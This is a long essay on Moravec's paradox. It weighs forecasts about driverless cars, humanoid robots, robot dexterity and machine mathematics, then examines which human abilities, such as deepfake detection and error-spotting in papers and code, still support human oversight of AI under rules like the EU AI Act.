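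4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 ≈ 340 miles

If a request takes 30 seconds, one adviser can answer at most 120 an hour, or about one every three miles. The figures are consistent with Brooks being right, but also with advisers spending most of their time waiting.

People also dispute whether advice from remote staff amounts to control. Senator Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, and all claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

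Brooks's score depends on what "driverless" means:

| Taxi forecast of January 2018 | If nobody is in the driver's seat | If nobody helps at all |
|---|---|---|
| A first service in a major city, with fixed stops: NET 2021 | Held, narrowly | Held |
| Free choice of pick-up and drop-off point: NET 2032 | Refuted in 2024 | Open |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities: NET 2028 | Open | Open |
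| All streets in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village: NET 2035 | Open | Open |

On the looser reading, the first item held only narrowly. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but it was in the suburbs of Phoenix. Brooks has agreed to count services with remote helpers toward the fifty cities, which makes his forecast easier to refute. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026. It had reached 14 by September, but it would still have to add 36 in 2027 to reach fifty.

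The looser reading fits the words of the 2032 forecast better. Brooks says that in 2018 people took a self-driving car to be one with no driver on board and no remote driver "offering control inputs". An adviser who tells the car to turn left comes close to offering control inputs, but the car still steers, brakes and chooses its own gap in the traffic. Brooks has a better defence in the word "arbitrary", because on the two dozen Waymo rides he took in 2025, the car chose where to pick him up and rarely stopped at his house. A human driver would usually stop closer, although human drivers also stop round the corner when they can't park.

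Brooks has also seen a driverless car fail in a situation that most people would have understood at once. A delivery truck was unloading a long pallet outside his house, on a steep and narrow street, when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of the car to protect the truck driver and made it back up three times. He believes that a remote adviser eventually turned it round.

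Driving does not yet quite meet the strict definition of ordinary use, which rules out a person standing by. About 70 advisers stand by for the whole fleet, roughly one for every forty cars, though none is assigned to a particular car. That is far fewer people than one driver per car would require, and the claim that driving in traffic would remain human work has failed.

### Running a race and crossing a living room

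Most humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape, keep their balance by a method about 56 years old, based on the zero-moment point. This is the spot on the floor where the upward push of the ground exactly cancels the robot's tendency to tip over. The robot stays up as long as this spot is within the outline of the supporting foot. Sensors in the soles measure the forces, and motors move the legs and body to keep the spot there. Engineers now add reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program controls thousands of simulated robots at once and learns from their falls on floors of varying grip and slope. Engineers then load it into the real robot.

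Humanoid robots have improved quickly. In April 2025, 21 of them started a half-marathon in Beijing, and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes. A year later a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won the race in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the men's world record. In November 2025 another Chinese robot walked 106 kilometres from Suzhou to Shanghai over three days. Robots have also become better at crossing rough ground. In early 2026 a robot 1.3 metres tall used its own depth camera to choose whether to step over, vault or climb obstacles up to 1.25 metres high.

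Brooks is not much impressed by these displays, which he calls "humanoid theater" because the robots move over hard surfaces and have practised the exact movements. The depth-camera work is a partial answer, since that robot had to react to what it saw. But an ordinary home has towels on the floor, narrow gaps between the furniture and doors with unfamiliar handles. Children of three or four can get about in such places, including up and down stairs. In mid-2026 Brooks, whose former company has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, knew of no home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step.

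His other objection is about safety. When a robot stumbles, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to save it, and if it falls anyway, the legs can hit whoever is nearby. Size makes this much worse. A robot with all its dimensions doubled has

2³ = 8 times

the mass, so the same movements take eight times the force. It also falls twice as far, which makes the energy of the fall sixteen times as great. People who feel safe next to a half-size humanoid are therefore learning little about a full-size one, and Brooks advises staying three metres away from those while they walk.

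Machines now walk reliably on level ground and run a half-marathon faster than any person, so Moravec's contrast no longer holds for locomotion on a clear course, though it still holds in a cluttered house. Brooks was right that nobody would demonstrate a robot suited to almost any home before 2026. It is too early to judge his newer forecast that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people until 2036 unless engineers find new kinds of mechanism.

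### Why hands are harder than legs

A running robot touches only the ground, and a simulator can imitate that contact well enough for training. Simulators are much less accurate about the contact between a hand and the thousands of different things it touches, many of which bend, slip or tear. A small error in the hand's force can break an egg it is meant to hold.

People handle objects largely by touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the vibrations of an object that has begun to slip, so that the fingers tighten before it falls. In a demonstration at Umeå University in Sweden, Roland Johansson filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long, although she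 could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand.

In September 2025 Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robot companies were collecting the wrong data. Tesla and the American company Figure planned to train humanoids mainly on videos of people using their hands. Supporters of this approach point out that neural networks learned from large amounts of data to recognise speech and pictures and to write text. Brooks replied that engineers first put that data into a form that suited the task, which they could do because people had long been recording sound, pictures and writing for one another. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

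He also thought the companies were training their programs to learn the wrong thing. The programs learn a policy, a rule for choosing the robot's next action directly from its current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The shortage of data goes beyond touch. Developers could train language models on text that people had already written, but somebody has to record nearly every hour of robot data on purpose, often by steering a robot's arms by hand. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI announced one of the largest collections, 270,000 hours of objects being handled. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 730 million hours to read the 11 trillion words that trained Llama 3, about 2,700 times the length of Generalist AI's collection.

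A reader of Brooks's essay pointed out that sceptics had wrongly said much the same about language, claiming that a machine could not learn to use words without experiencing the things they refer to. The comparison has some force, because LeCun made that mistake about the object on the table. But in that case the text contained the information the machine needed. A video shows a sponge being squashed, but hardly shows how firmly somebody is gripping a glass. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job and an independent life. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that no one can find keys in a bag without feeling for them.

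Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told journalists in March 2025 that it was "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Brooks's claim can't be confirmed until September 2035, though it could be refuted sooner, and people are most likely to disagree about what counts as minimal dexterity. Since 2024 a humanoid called Digit has been moving plastic crates in an American warehouse for a paying customer. It's unclear whether anyone makes a profit from this, or whether lifting a crate takes dexterity.

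### One good film or a hundred attempts

Most people know robot hands from films, which are poor evidence of reliability. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 20% of the time. If its makers film ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one success to show is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A person out of view can also be controlling the robot in a film. Brooks observed at the end of 2025 that humanoid companies released videos of robots handling things by themselves, but that a person was controlling the robot in every live demonstration of this. A film can establish a first demonstration if the robot worked alone, but repeated trials are needed to show that it performs reliably.

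The best trials in real homes come from Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco. In April 2025 it tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. A wheeled robot with two arms put dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket. The company mostly reported how much of each job the robot completed, which gives higher scores than counting only finished jobs. In November 2025 a successor model that had also learned from its own mistakes folded clothes in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours and made espresso for thirteen hours. It succeeded in over 90% of trials on every task except folding the most varied clothes.

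Laundry is easier for robots than it looks. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks's, noted that the usual training method records no force at the wrist, gives little control of separate fingers and is accurate to perhaps one to three centimetres. These limits matter little when handling a towel. Holson proposed fifteen harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence tried several of them, including washing a greasy pan and using a key, after training its robots on each. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average.

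Robots do worse at longer household jobs because mistakes accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a twenty-step job only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In a contest that ended in late 2025, programs had to do fifty long chores in simulated homes, and the winner scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished work. Robots still pose little threat to the jobs of the cooks and gardeners Pinker wrote about.

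### Language models at the controls

In 2026 researchers began letting general models such as GPT-6 Astra operate robots directly. The model, which has had no special training on robots, receives camera images, writes code to work out where things are, and sends commands like "move the gripper here and close it". *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, November 2026) compared such models.

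On 19 tabletop tasks with a real two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.5 out of 100, with credit for partial success. The older π0.5 scored 47.75, even though it had trained on ten hours of demonstrations per task. GPT-6 Astra's cameras gave it an advantage because they also measured distance. On the "unseen" tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored only 8 out of 20, though π0.5 scored 4.

In simulation, without the distance measurements, GPT-6 Astra completed 47% of attempts at 42 tasks. The best specialised robot model in the comparison completed 14%. GPT-6 Astra's success rate had been 22% when other researchers connected it to the robot with different software, less than half of what it achieved with better tools.

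Yuan and colleagues found four main causes of failure across thirteen models:

| Cause | Typical mistake | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Visual understanding | Taking an upside-down cup for an upright one | 12–24% of trials for older Qwen models; none for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Spatial grounding | Choosing different points on an object in two camera views | 31.5% of attempts for the most accurate model, GPT-6.1 Sol |
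| Geometry in code | Converting between coordinate systems the wrong way round | 47–82% of calculations for older Qwen models; none for GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Embodied reasoning | Reaching for an object with the wrist at an impossible angle | 26% for GLM-5.3 Flash on picking and placing; less for newer Qwen and GPT models |

The best models still often make mistakes in spatial grounding. To locate the handle of a cup, the model marks it in pictures from two cameras. Each mark defines a line from the camera into the room, and the handle is where the lines meet. If the model marks a slightly different point in each picture, the lines miss each other and the software rejects the result. Vision-language models had similar trouble with tangled lines and rotated shapes in the children's puzzles.

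The robots in these simulated tests had no sense of touch, and touch is not among the four causes. That counts a little against Brooks, since a model can evidently do a good deal with cameras alone. But tabletop tasks require little sense of touch, and GPT-6 Astra did worst on the tasks that required precision, where it succeeded 21% of the time. It also had trouble using two hands together. The models were also very slow. Each attempt could last up to three hours, and GPT-6 Astra took 43 minutes on average to reach a score of 25 out of 100. Each attempt cost about $21 in total.

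Of the three skills, using hands has therefore changed least since Moravec wrote. The first demonstration was in 1961, when Heinrich Ernst's computer-controlled hand at MIT found blocks by touch and stacked them. Since then, robots have come into ordinary use only for handling single light objects, as reflected in the score for Pinker's pencil, though they have recently become reliable at a few practised jobs such as folding T-shirts. No robot comes near matching the range of things an eight-year-old can do by hand. Brooks's forecast that dexterous hands would not be generally available before 2030 is still safe. So is his prediction that deployed robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, although he will need to define "pathetic" before it can be judged.

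## Does anything predict which human abilities machines match next?

Machines became reliable at recognising objects in 2015, at answering everyday questions in 2022, at driving on mapped city streets in the mid-2020s and at proving difficult theorems in 2025. They are still unreliable at most manual work. A rule that could have predicted this order would be worth applying to the remaining abilities. Writers have proposed four predictors: how long the ability has been evolving, how much recorded data there is, whether a computer can check success by itself, and how tidy the task is.

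### A genome too small to hold a brain

The idea that older evolved abilities are harder to copy than newer ones goes back to Moravec. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, found this idea incomplete, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil tried to specify more precisely what evolution had improved.

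The argument begins with storage. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If recording the strength of one takes a byte, recording them all takes 100 trillion bytes. The genome fits into only about 750 million bytes (Erdil's own figure is 400 million). The brain therefore holds at least

100,000,000,000,000 ÷ 750,000,000 ≈ 130,000

times as much as the genes could specify. Genes can still set the brain's general layout, some instincts and the way its connections change with experience. In AI terms, evolution did the work of the engineers who design a network and its training procedure, and each child then goes through the training from the beginning.

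Erdil next compares that training with a language model's. The brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, which makes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The best models of 2024 had used at least as much computing and far more data, but people still did many things better. Erdil concludes that the brain has better ways of learning, at least for some tasks.

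Those should be the tasks that were under strong natural selection for a long time. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it does little for an animal whose companions are bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too recent. This argument assumes that there were better designs left to find. If evolution found the best one early, the extra time made no difference. Erdil admits that the evidence on this point is not decisive.

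Nobody can measure past selection directly, so Erdil suggests looking instead at how much people differ at a task after equal training. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but no such gap exists in the efficiency of people's metabolisms. People also tend to call a task hard when the best are far better than the rest, which would explain why chess looks harder than walking. On this view, machines should first match people at the tasks where people differ most.

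A reader who commented on Erdil's essay at the Effective Altruism Forum objected that bodily skill also varies enormously, as Olympic gymnasts show. Another replied that running is an old skill but gymnastics is not. An ordinary person of thirty could walk a marathon in nine hours, about 4.5 times the fastest time of about two hours, but 4.5 times as much thinking time would not let an ordinary player beat a chess champion. This reply preserves the rule but makes it harder to apply, because the differences between people were supposed to reveal which skills are old, and now one has to know which skills are old before deciding which differences count.

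Object recognition counts against the theory. It is among the oldest abilities, nearly everyone is good at it, and machines matched it ten years before they were reliable at difficult mathematics. Erdil could reply with the essay's own point that plenty of data can make up for a worse way of learning, but then the prediction would depend on the amount of data rather than on the theory.

Erdil also listed the work that machines should take over earlier and later than the rest:

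| Forecast of December 2024 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | Right for mathematics, partly right for AI research |
| Early: software engineering | Right for well-specified work |
| Early: novels, music and digital art | Partly right |
| Early: much of senior management, mostly as a help to human managers | Not yet |
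| Late: car repair, plumbing and surgery | Right so far |

Much of the evidence for these scores comes from Rob Wiblin's podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July. By then the best models often completed programming tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours, and Claude wrote 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. When Anthropic compared Claude Mythos with its own staff in AI research, the model had a better idea only 20% of the time in cases where researchers thought they had chosen a good direction.

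There is less evidence on art. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at Epoch AI describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on a draft article and still preferring to start again from scratch. But this was an article rather than a novel, and better models have come out since.

The list deserves some credit, but less than the table suggests, because it gives an order without dates and models were already writing useful programs when Erdil made it.

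### Data to learn from and a way to check the answer

In a later essay, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) expected machines to match people first where machines have the most data and the brain's ways of learning give people the least advantage. Erdil also recalls that in 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford wrote that what computers can do depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. That criterion soon became useless because neural networks could learn from examples instead.

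The amount of data fits all five abilities, at least roughly. There were millions of labelled photographs by 2010 and trillions of words on the web. Driving data came more slowly, because companies had to send out cars to collect it. For mathematics, Erdil named the lack of plentiful, good data as the only obstacle, and hardly anybody had recorded what hands do and feel. Suppose one sorts the abilities into two with a lot of data, one in between and two with little. There are

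5! ÷ (2! × 1! × 2!) = 30

ways to do this, so a random sorting would be right once in thirty tries. That would be impressive in a forecast from 2005, but it's easy to do in hindsight. The amount of data is also not a fixed property of an ability. Labelled photographs were scarce until Fei-Fei Li paid people to label them.

Robots can learn some skills from surprisingly little task-specific data. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a program that learned to fold laundry from 37 hours of robot recordings, on top of more general training. Shirts took up 21.9 of those hours and towels only 3, but the robot folded the towel within the five-minute limit in every trial, while the older model π0 did so in 55% of trials. What the new program learned from shirts evidently helped it fold towels.

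The training data for mathematics eventually came from another source. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Each marked attempt is a new example that no mathematician had to write. This works for proofs and computer code, which a program can check, but not for legal arguments or novels. Wiblin reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and many others have found that the density of such feedback is about the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest.

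Whether a computer can check the answers helps to predict how quickly machines will improve at something they can already do a little, but it doesn't by itself predict when they will start. Computers have been able to check formal proofs since about 1970, yet object recognition came before mathematics. A model that never succeeds can't learn from rewards for success, so language models first had to learn enough from text to get some problems right.

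Companies also put more effort into work that pays, and the effect of this is hard to separate from either rule. Epoch AI counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with median pay of $133,000, and 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. That makes the market for programming about nine times as large as the one for writing. Machines might therefore have improved faster at coding than at prose even if both were equally easy to check.

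### Tidy tasks and messy ones

A tidy task has a clear goal, provides all the necessary information, and soon produces a result. Running a business is messy because the manager has to decide what to pay attention to and may wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

GDPval, a test made by OpenAI, consists of well-defined tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025 the best models beat experienced professionals on about 40% of them. By mid-2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but by then the graders were AI models. In a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, models start with $500 and run a vending machine. They end with around $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the designers think a good human player would make over $60,000.

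Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to about $2,000. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so this is better evidence of the kind of mistakes the model makes than of how it compares with a human manager.

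Messiness may delay machines without stopping them. According to Epoch AI, when models have to work by looking at a computer screen and clicking, the tasks they can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter. But both task lengths double about twice a year. The gap is roughly five to seven doublings, so screen work is only about three years behind. Wiblin knows of no measurement that would show whether the gap between tidy and messy work in general is closing.

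The table shows when someone using each rule would have expected machines to match the five abilities. The ratings are rough, and somebody else might reasonably change a few.

| Ability and date of reliable performance | Evolution | Data | Checking | Tidiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition (2015) | Late | Early | Early | Early |
| Language (2022) | Early | Early | Unclear | Late |
| Driving on mapped streets (mid-2020s) | Late | Middle | Middle | Late |
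| Mathematics (2025) | Early | Late | Early | Early |
| Dexterity (not yet) | Late | Late | Late | Late |

All four rules put dexterity late, so the slow progress of robot hands doesn't favor any one of them. Language is marked "unclear" for checking because a program can easily check whether a model predicted the next word of a text, but not whether it gave good advice. When the definition of a check is this loose, one can explain nearly any success afterwards.

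### Was there ever a paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that there is anything here to explain. In January 2026 he argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot one rating against the other. In his view researchers have looked only at the tasks that interest them, which come from two of the four cells in this table:

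| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling how bright a picture is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, but researchers rarely write papers about them. Tasks that are hard for both get little serious attention because there is almost no progress to report. Researchers are interested in soccer, which is easier for people, because people show that it can be done, and in web search, which is easier for machines, because it is so useful.

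A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each cell, so that what is hard for people says nothing about what is hard for machines. Researchers then ignore nine-tenths of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. Of the 110 tasks they still consider that are easy for people, 100 are hard for machines:

100 ÷ 110 ≈ 91%

They would see a striking paradox where none exists.

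Narayanan also finds the evolutionary explanation dubious. Moravec praised the reasoning of programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner, but these worked only in narrow settings where people had specified all the rules. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that is easy for them. The main ideas behind the breakthrough in computer vision already existed when Moravec published his book in 1988, so progress required faster chips rather than copying a billion years of evolution.

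The objection does not rule out a weaker claim. *Mind Children* compared a few particular skills, and it was right about the machines of its day. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a blog post that also attributes the paradox to the choice of examples, concludes that human and machine difficulty are poorly correlated rather than opposite. An easy task for a person may therefore still be very hard for a machine. The choice of examples also can't explain why so many of the tasks in the top right-hand cell involve a body. One possible explanation is the shortage of recorded data about touch.

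Narayanan's doubts about machine reasoning have held up less well in mathematics than in other fields. He wrote that reasoning able to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and suggested this might be because work in those fields can't be checked automatically. Mathematics does have automatic checks, and machines made extraordinary progress in it over the following months. This progress fits his explanation but is hard to reconcile with his wider view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth.

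### What AI researchers expected in 2016

A list of tasks fixed in advance partly answers Narayanan, because nobody could drop the awkward ones later. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) drew up 32 tasks and asked AI researchers in May and June 2016 when machines would be able to do them. All 352 respondents had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Each task went to a random group of them, usually 30 to 45 people.

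| Task in the survey | Median forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 5.6 years (2022) | Not done by December 2026 | About 5 years too optimistic so far |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 years (2028) | In effect, April 2026 | About 2 years too pessimistic |
| Do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 years (2050) | Late 2025 | About 24 years too pessimistic |
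| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and choose which to prove | 43.4 years (about 2060) | Proving, 2026; choosing, unclear | About 33 years too pessimistic for proving |

**Laundry.** The wording requires speed as well as skill. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot research, puts the success rate on T-shirts above 80%, but notes that researchers have tested few kinds of garment and have not shown success with thin or slippery fabrics. In the simulated trials of *FabricBench* (2026), no program folded a T-shirt more than 36% of the time. The towel trials allowed five minutes, and a shop assistant would have to work much faster than that.

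**Running.** No robot has raced the best human runners over 5 kilometres. But the robot that won the 21.1-kilometre Beijing half-marathon in April 2026, finding its own way according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), covered each 5 kilometres in an average of

50 min 26 s × 5 ÷ 21.1 ≈ 11 min 57 s

and no person has ever run 5 kilometres in under twelve minutes.

**The Putnam** is a yearly contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student got 90. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad in July, a year after the best models had got 35 points out of 42.

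**Research.** In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few had tried to disprove it. In June the best model solved six or seven of the ten research problems in a test described in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). By October OpenAI was releasing 722 research papers with solutions found by AI, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided who should get its million-dollar prize. People still chose most of these problems, so it remains in doubt whether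 machines have met the last part of the survey's wording.

The researchers were therefore too optimistic about hands, slightly too pessimistic about legs and far too pessimistic about mathematics, so their errors about physical skills went in both directions. They were also too optimistic about hands when they expected robots to assemble any LEGO set by 2024, which no robot is known to have done. They were close on language, with a median date of 2024 for machines to translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person.

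These four tasks make the contrast look sharper than the full list of 32 would, and such medians depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the same team asked in 2023 about machines that could do every task, people asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. But halving the number of years forecast for mathematical research would still leave that forecast about eleven years too late.

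AI researchers often repeat Moravec's paradox, but they also did not use it in their forecasts. They put laundry first and mathematical research last. Applying the paradox in 2016 would have correctly put the two mathematical tasks ahead of laundry.

Forecasts for mathematics slowly became more accurate in later surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* includes answers from a small group surveyed in 2019. Three of them gave dates for laundry, with a median of five years for an even chance of success. Only one gave a date for the Putnam, also five years. That turned out to be only about a year too early, but one person's forecast shows little about what the field expected. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who still expected laundry within ten years but put publishable theorems 22 years away and solving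 a problem as important as the Riemann hypothesis 27 years away.

The 2023 survey also asked some of the researchers to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over. Computing and mathematics drew the most answers, 91, followed by science, health care, management and the arts. That list includes all four kinds of work that Erdil expected machines to take over early. The researchers may have been thinking of their own jobs, since the survey had just asked them when machines would replace AI researchers. Machines have since made the most progress in computing and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It is too early to say whether Erdil or the researchers were right about management, where programs can't do this.

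## Which human advantages does oversight of AI depend on, and which still hold?

Laws and workplaces already rely on people to supervise AI, even though experts have been poor at predicting which human abilities machines will match. The most explicit rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee systems the law calls high-risk while they are in use. These include systems that sort job applications, mark exams or assess borrowers. An overseer must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, overrule it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar. When a system identifies people from a distance, for instance with a street camera, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although governments can make exceptions for police and border work.

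The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties begin in August 2028, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Rules like these assume that people contribute one or more of four things:

| What people are assumed to contribute | A rule or practice that assumes it | State of the advantage in December 2026 |
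|---|---|---|
| Seeing for themselves what is in a picture or a room | German banks may identify new customers by video call, with a trained employee checking the face | Nearly gone for still pictures of faces, uncertain for video |
| Noticing that an output makes no sense | Software teams have a colleague review each change to a program | Gone for many kinds of error, but people still notice some that machines miss |
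| Understanding what others want in context | EU data protection law lets people ask for a human to reconsider certain automated decisions | Still holds, partly because people know things nobody has told the machine |
| Being present to inspect or stop a machine | EU law requires an emergency stop on most machinery | Still holds, if the person is paying attention |

### Telling real faces and videos from fakes

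In the German video calls, the employee compares the caller's face with the photograph on an identity card. The employee also has to notice if the face is a deepfake, meaning one made or altered with AI. Spotting a deepfake is a different skill from understanding what a picture shows, where AI models still fail some tests that children pass.

People do little better than chance at telling whether a face in a still picture is real. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies in which 13,197 people made this judgment, and they were right 56.1% of the time. In experiments that tried to improve people's detection, they were right 62.2% of the time. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people did significantly better than chance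 with both faces and voices. This means that luck is an unlikely explanation, not that people did much better than chance, since even a score of 56% is statistically significant if enough people take the test.

Programs can be far better than people at telling real faces from generated ones. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 200 faces to each of 2,203 students, who got 49% right, while a neural network got 97%. The students judged 67% of the real faces to be real, but also 69% of the fakes. The researchers had removed fakes with visible flaws, which made the task harder, but the program that made the faces dates from about 2020. People had therefore lost most of this advantage before current image generators existed. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found that 165 people averaged 54% on newer pictures chosen because they were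 difficult.

Video gives people more information. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also showed 70 ten-second clips of people talking to 1,901 students, who got 63% right, recognising 75% of the real videos and half of the fakes. The better of two detection programs got 49%, because it rejected 86% of the real videos. If a bank's employees did as well as the students on 1,000 calls, ten of them fake, they would catch five of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 248 honest customers. Real employees should do better, since they can ask a caller to turn sideways or tilt the card.

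People beat programs by a wider margin in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026). A judge had earlier asked researchers at Northwestern University for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, and detection programs could not tell that it was fake. For the study, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing ordinary things such as drinking coffee, and the researchers swapped faces in the recordings. People judged 78.4% of these videos correctly, while 95 detection programs averaged 53.7%. An average is a little unfair to the programs, because a bank would buy the best one, but their scores were all close together, so the best can't have been much better.

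Both studies altered real footage, and the human advantage may disappear when AI generates the whole clip. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people silent clips, including some that Google's Veo 3 had made from written descriptions. The viewers called 57% of the Veo clips real, and only 64% of the genuine ones. There were only six Veo clips, so a different set could easily change the exact figures, but these viewers evidently could barely tell the Veo clips from the genuine ones.

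Sound and close-ups seem to help people. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used videos that people watch for soothing sounds, such as a knife cutting soap or a brush on fabric. Ten people identified 87.5% of the clips correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best of eleven models, identified 70.6%. The ten included researchers who work on video generation, so an ordinary employee might do worse. All these video studies used generators from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how well people would detect fakes made in December 2026.

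### Finding mistakes in papers and programs

Under Article 14, overseers are expected to spot anomalies. The closest measurements of this ability come from reviewers of scientific papers and computer code. People are not very good at finding errors in papers. In a 2008 experiment at the *British Medical Journal*, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in a paper, and about 600 reviewers found, on average, fewer than three each.

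The best AI systems now find most errors of this kind. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 61% and 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics, and 77% and 81% in machine learning, while two smaller specialised models found almost none. The papers and errors differ from those of 2008, so the comparison with human reviewers is rough, but the gap is large. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter to an author who has to answer every comment.

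For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

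The comparison favours people because it uses the best of up to three human reviewers. But it also favours AI, because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and so could leave out their weaker ones, while human reviews contained almost nine on average. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. They misunderstood the conventions of small research fields, lost track of long papers and exaggerated minor problems.

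For code, the best evidence is a test that Microsoft researchers built from the history of real projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI could both write and review programs with hardly any human supervision. They collected bugs that human reviewers had caught before a project accepted a change, and others that people found only after the review. AI reviewers then examined each original change without being told that it contained a bug. The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found later. The best score across both groups of bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026.

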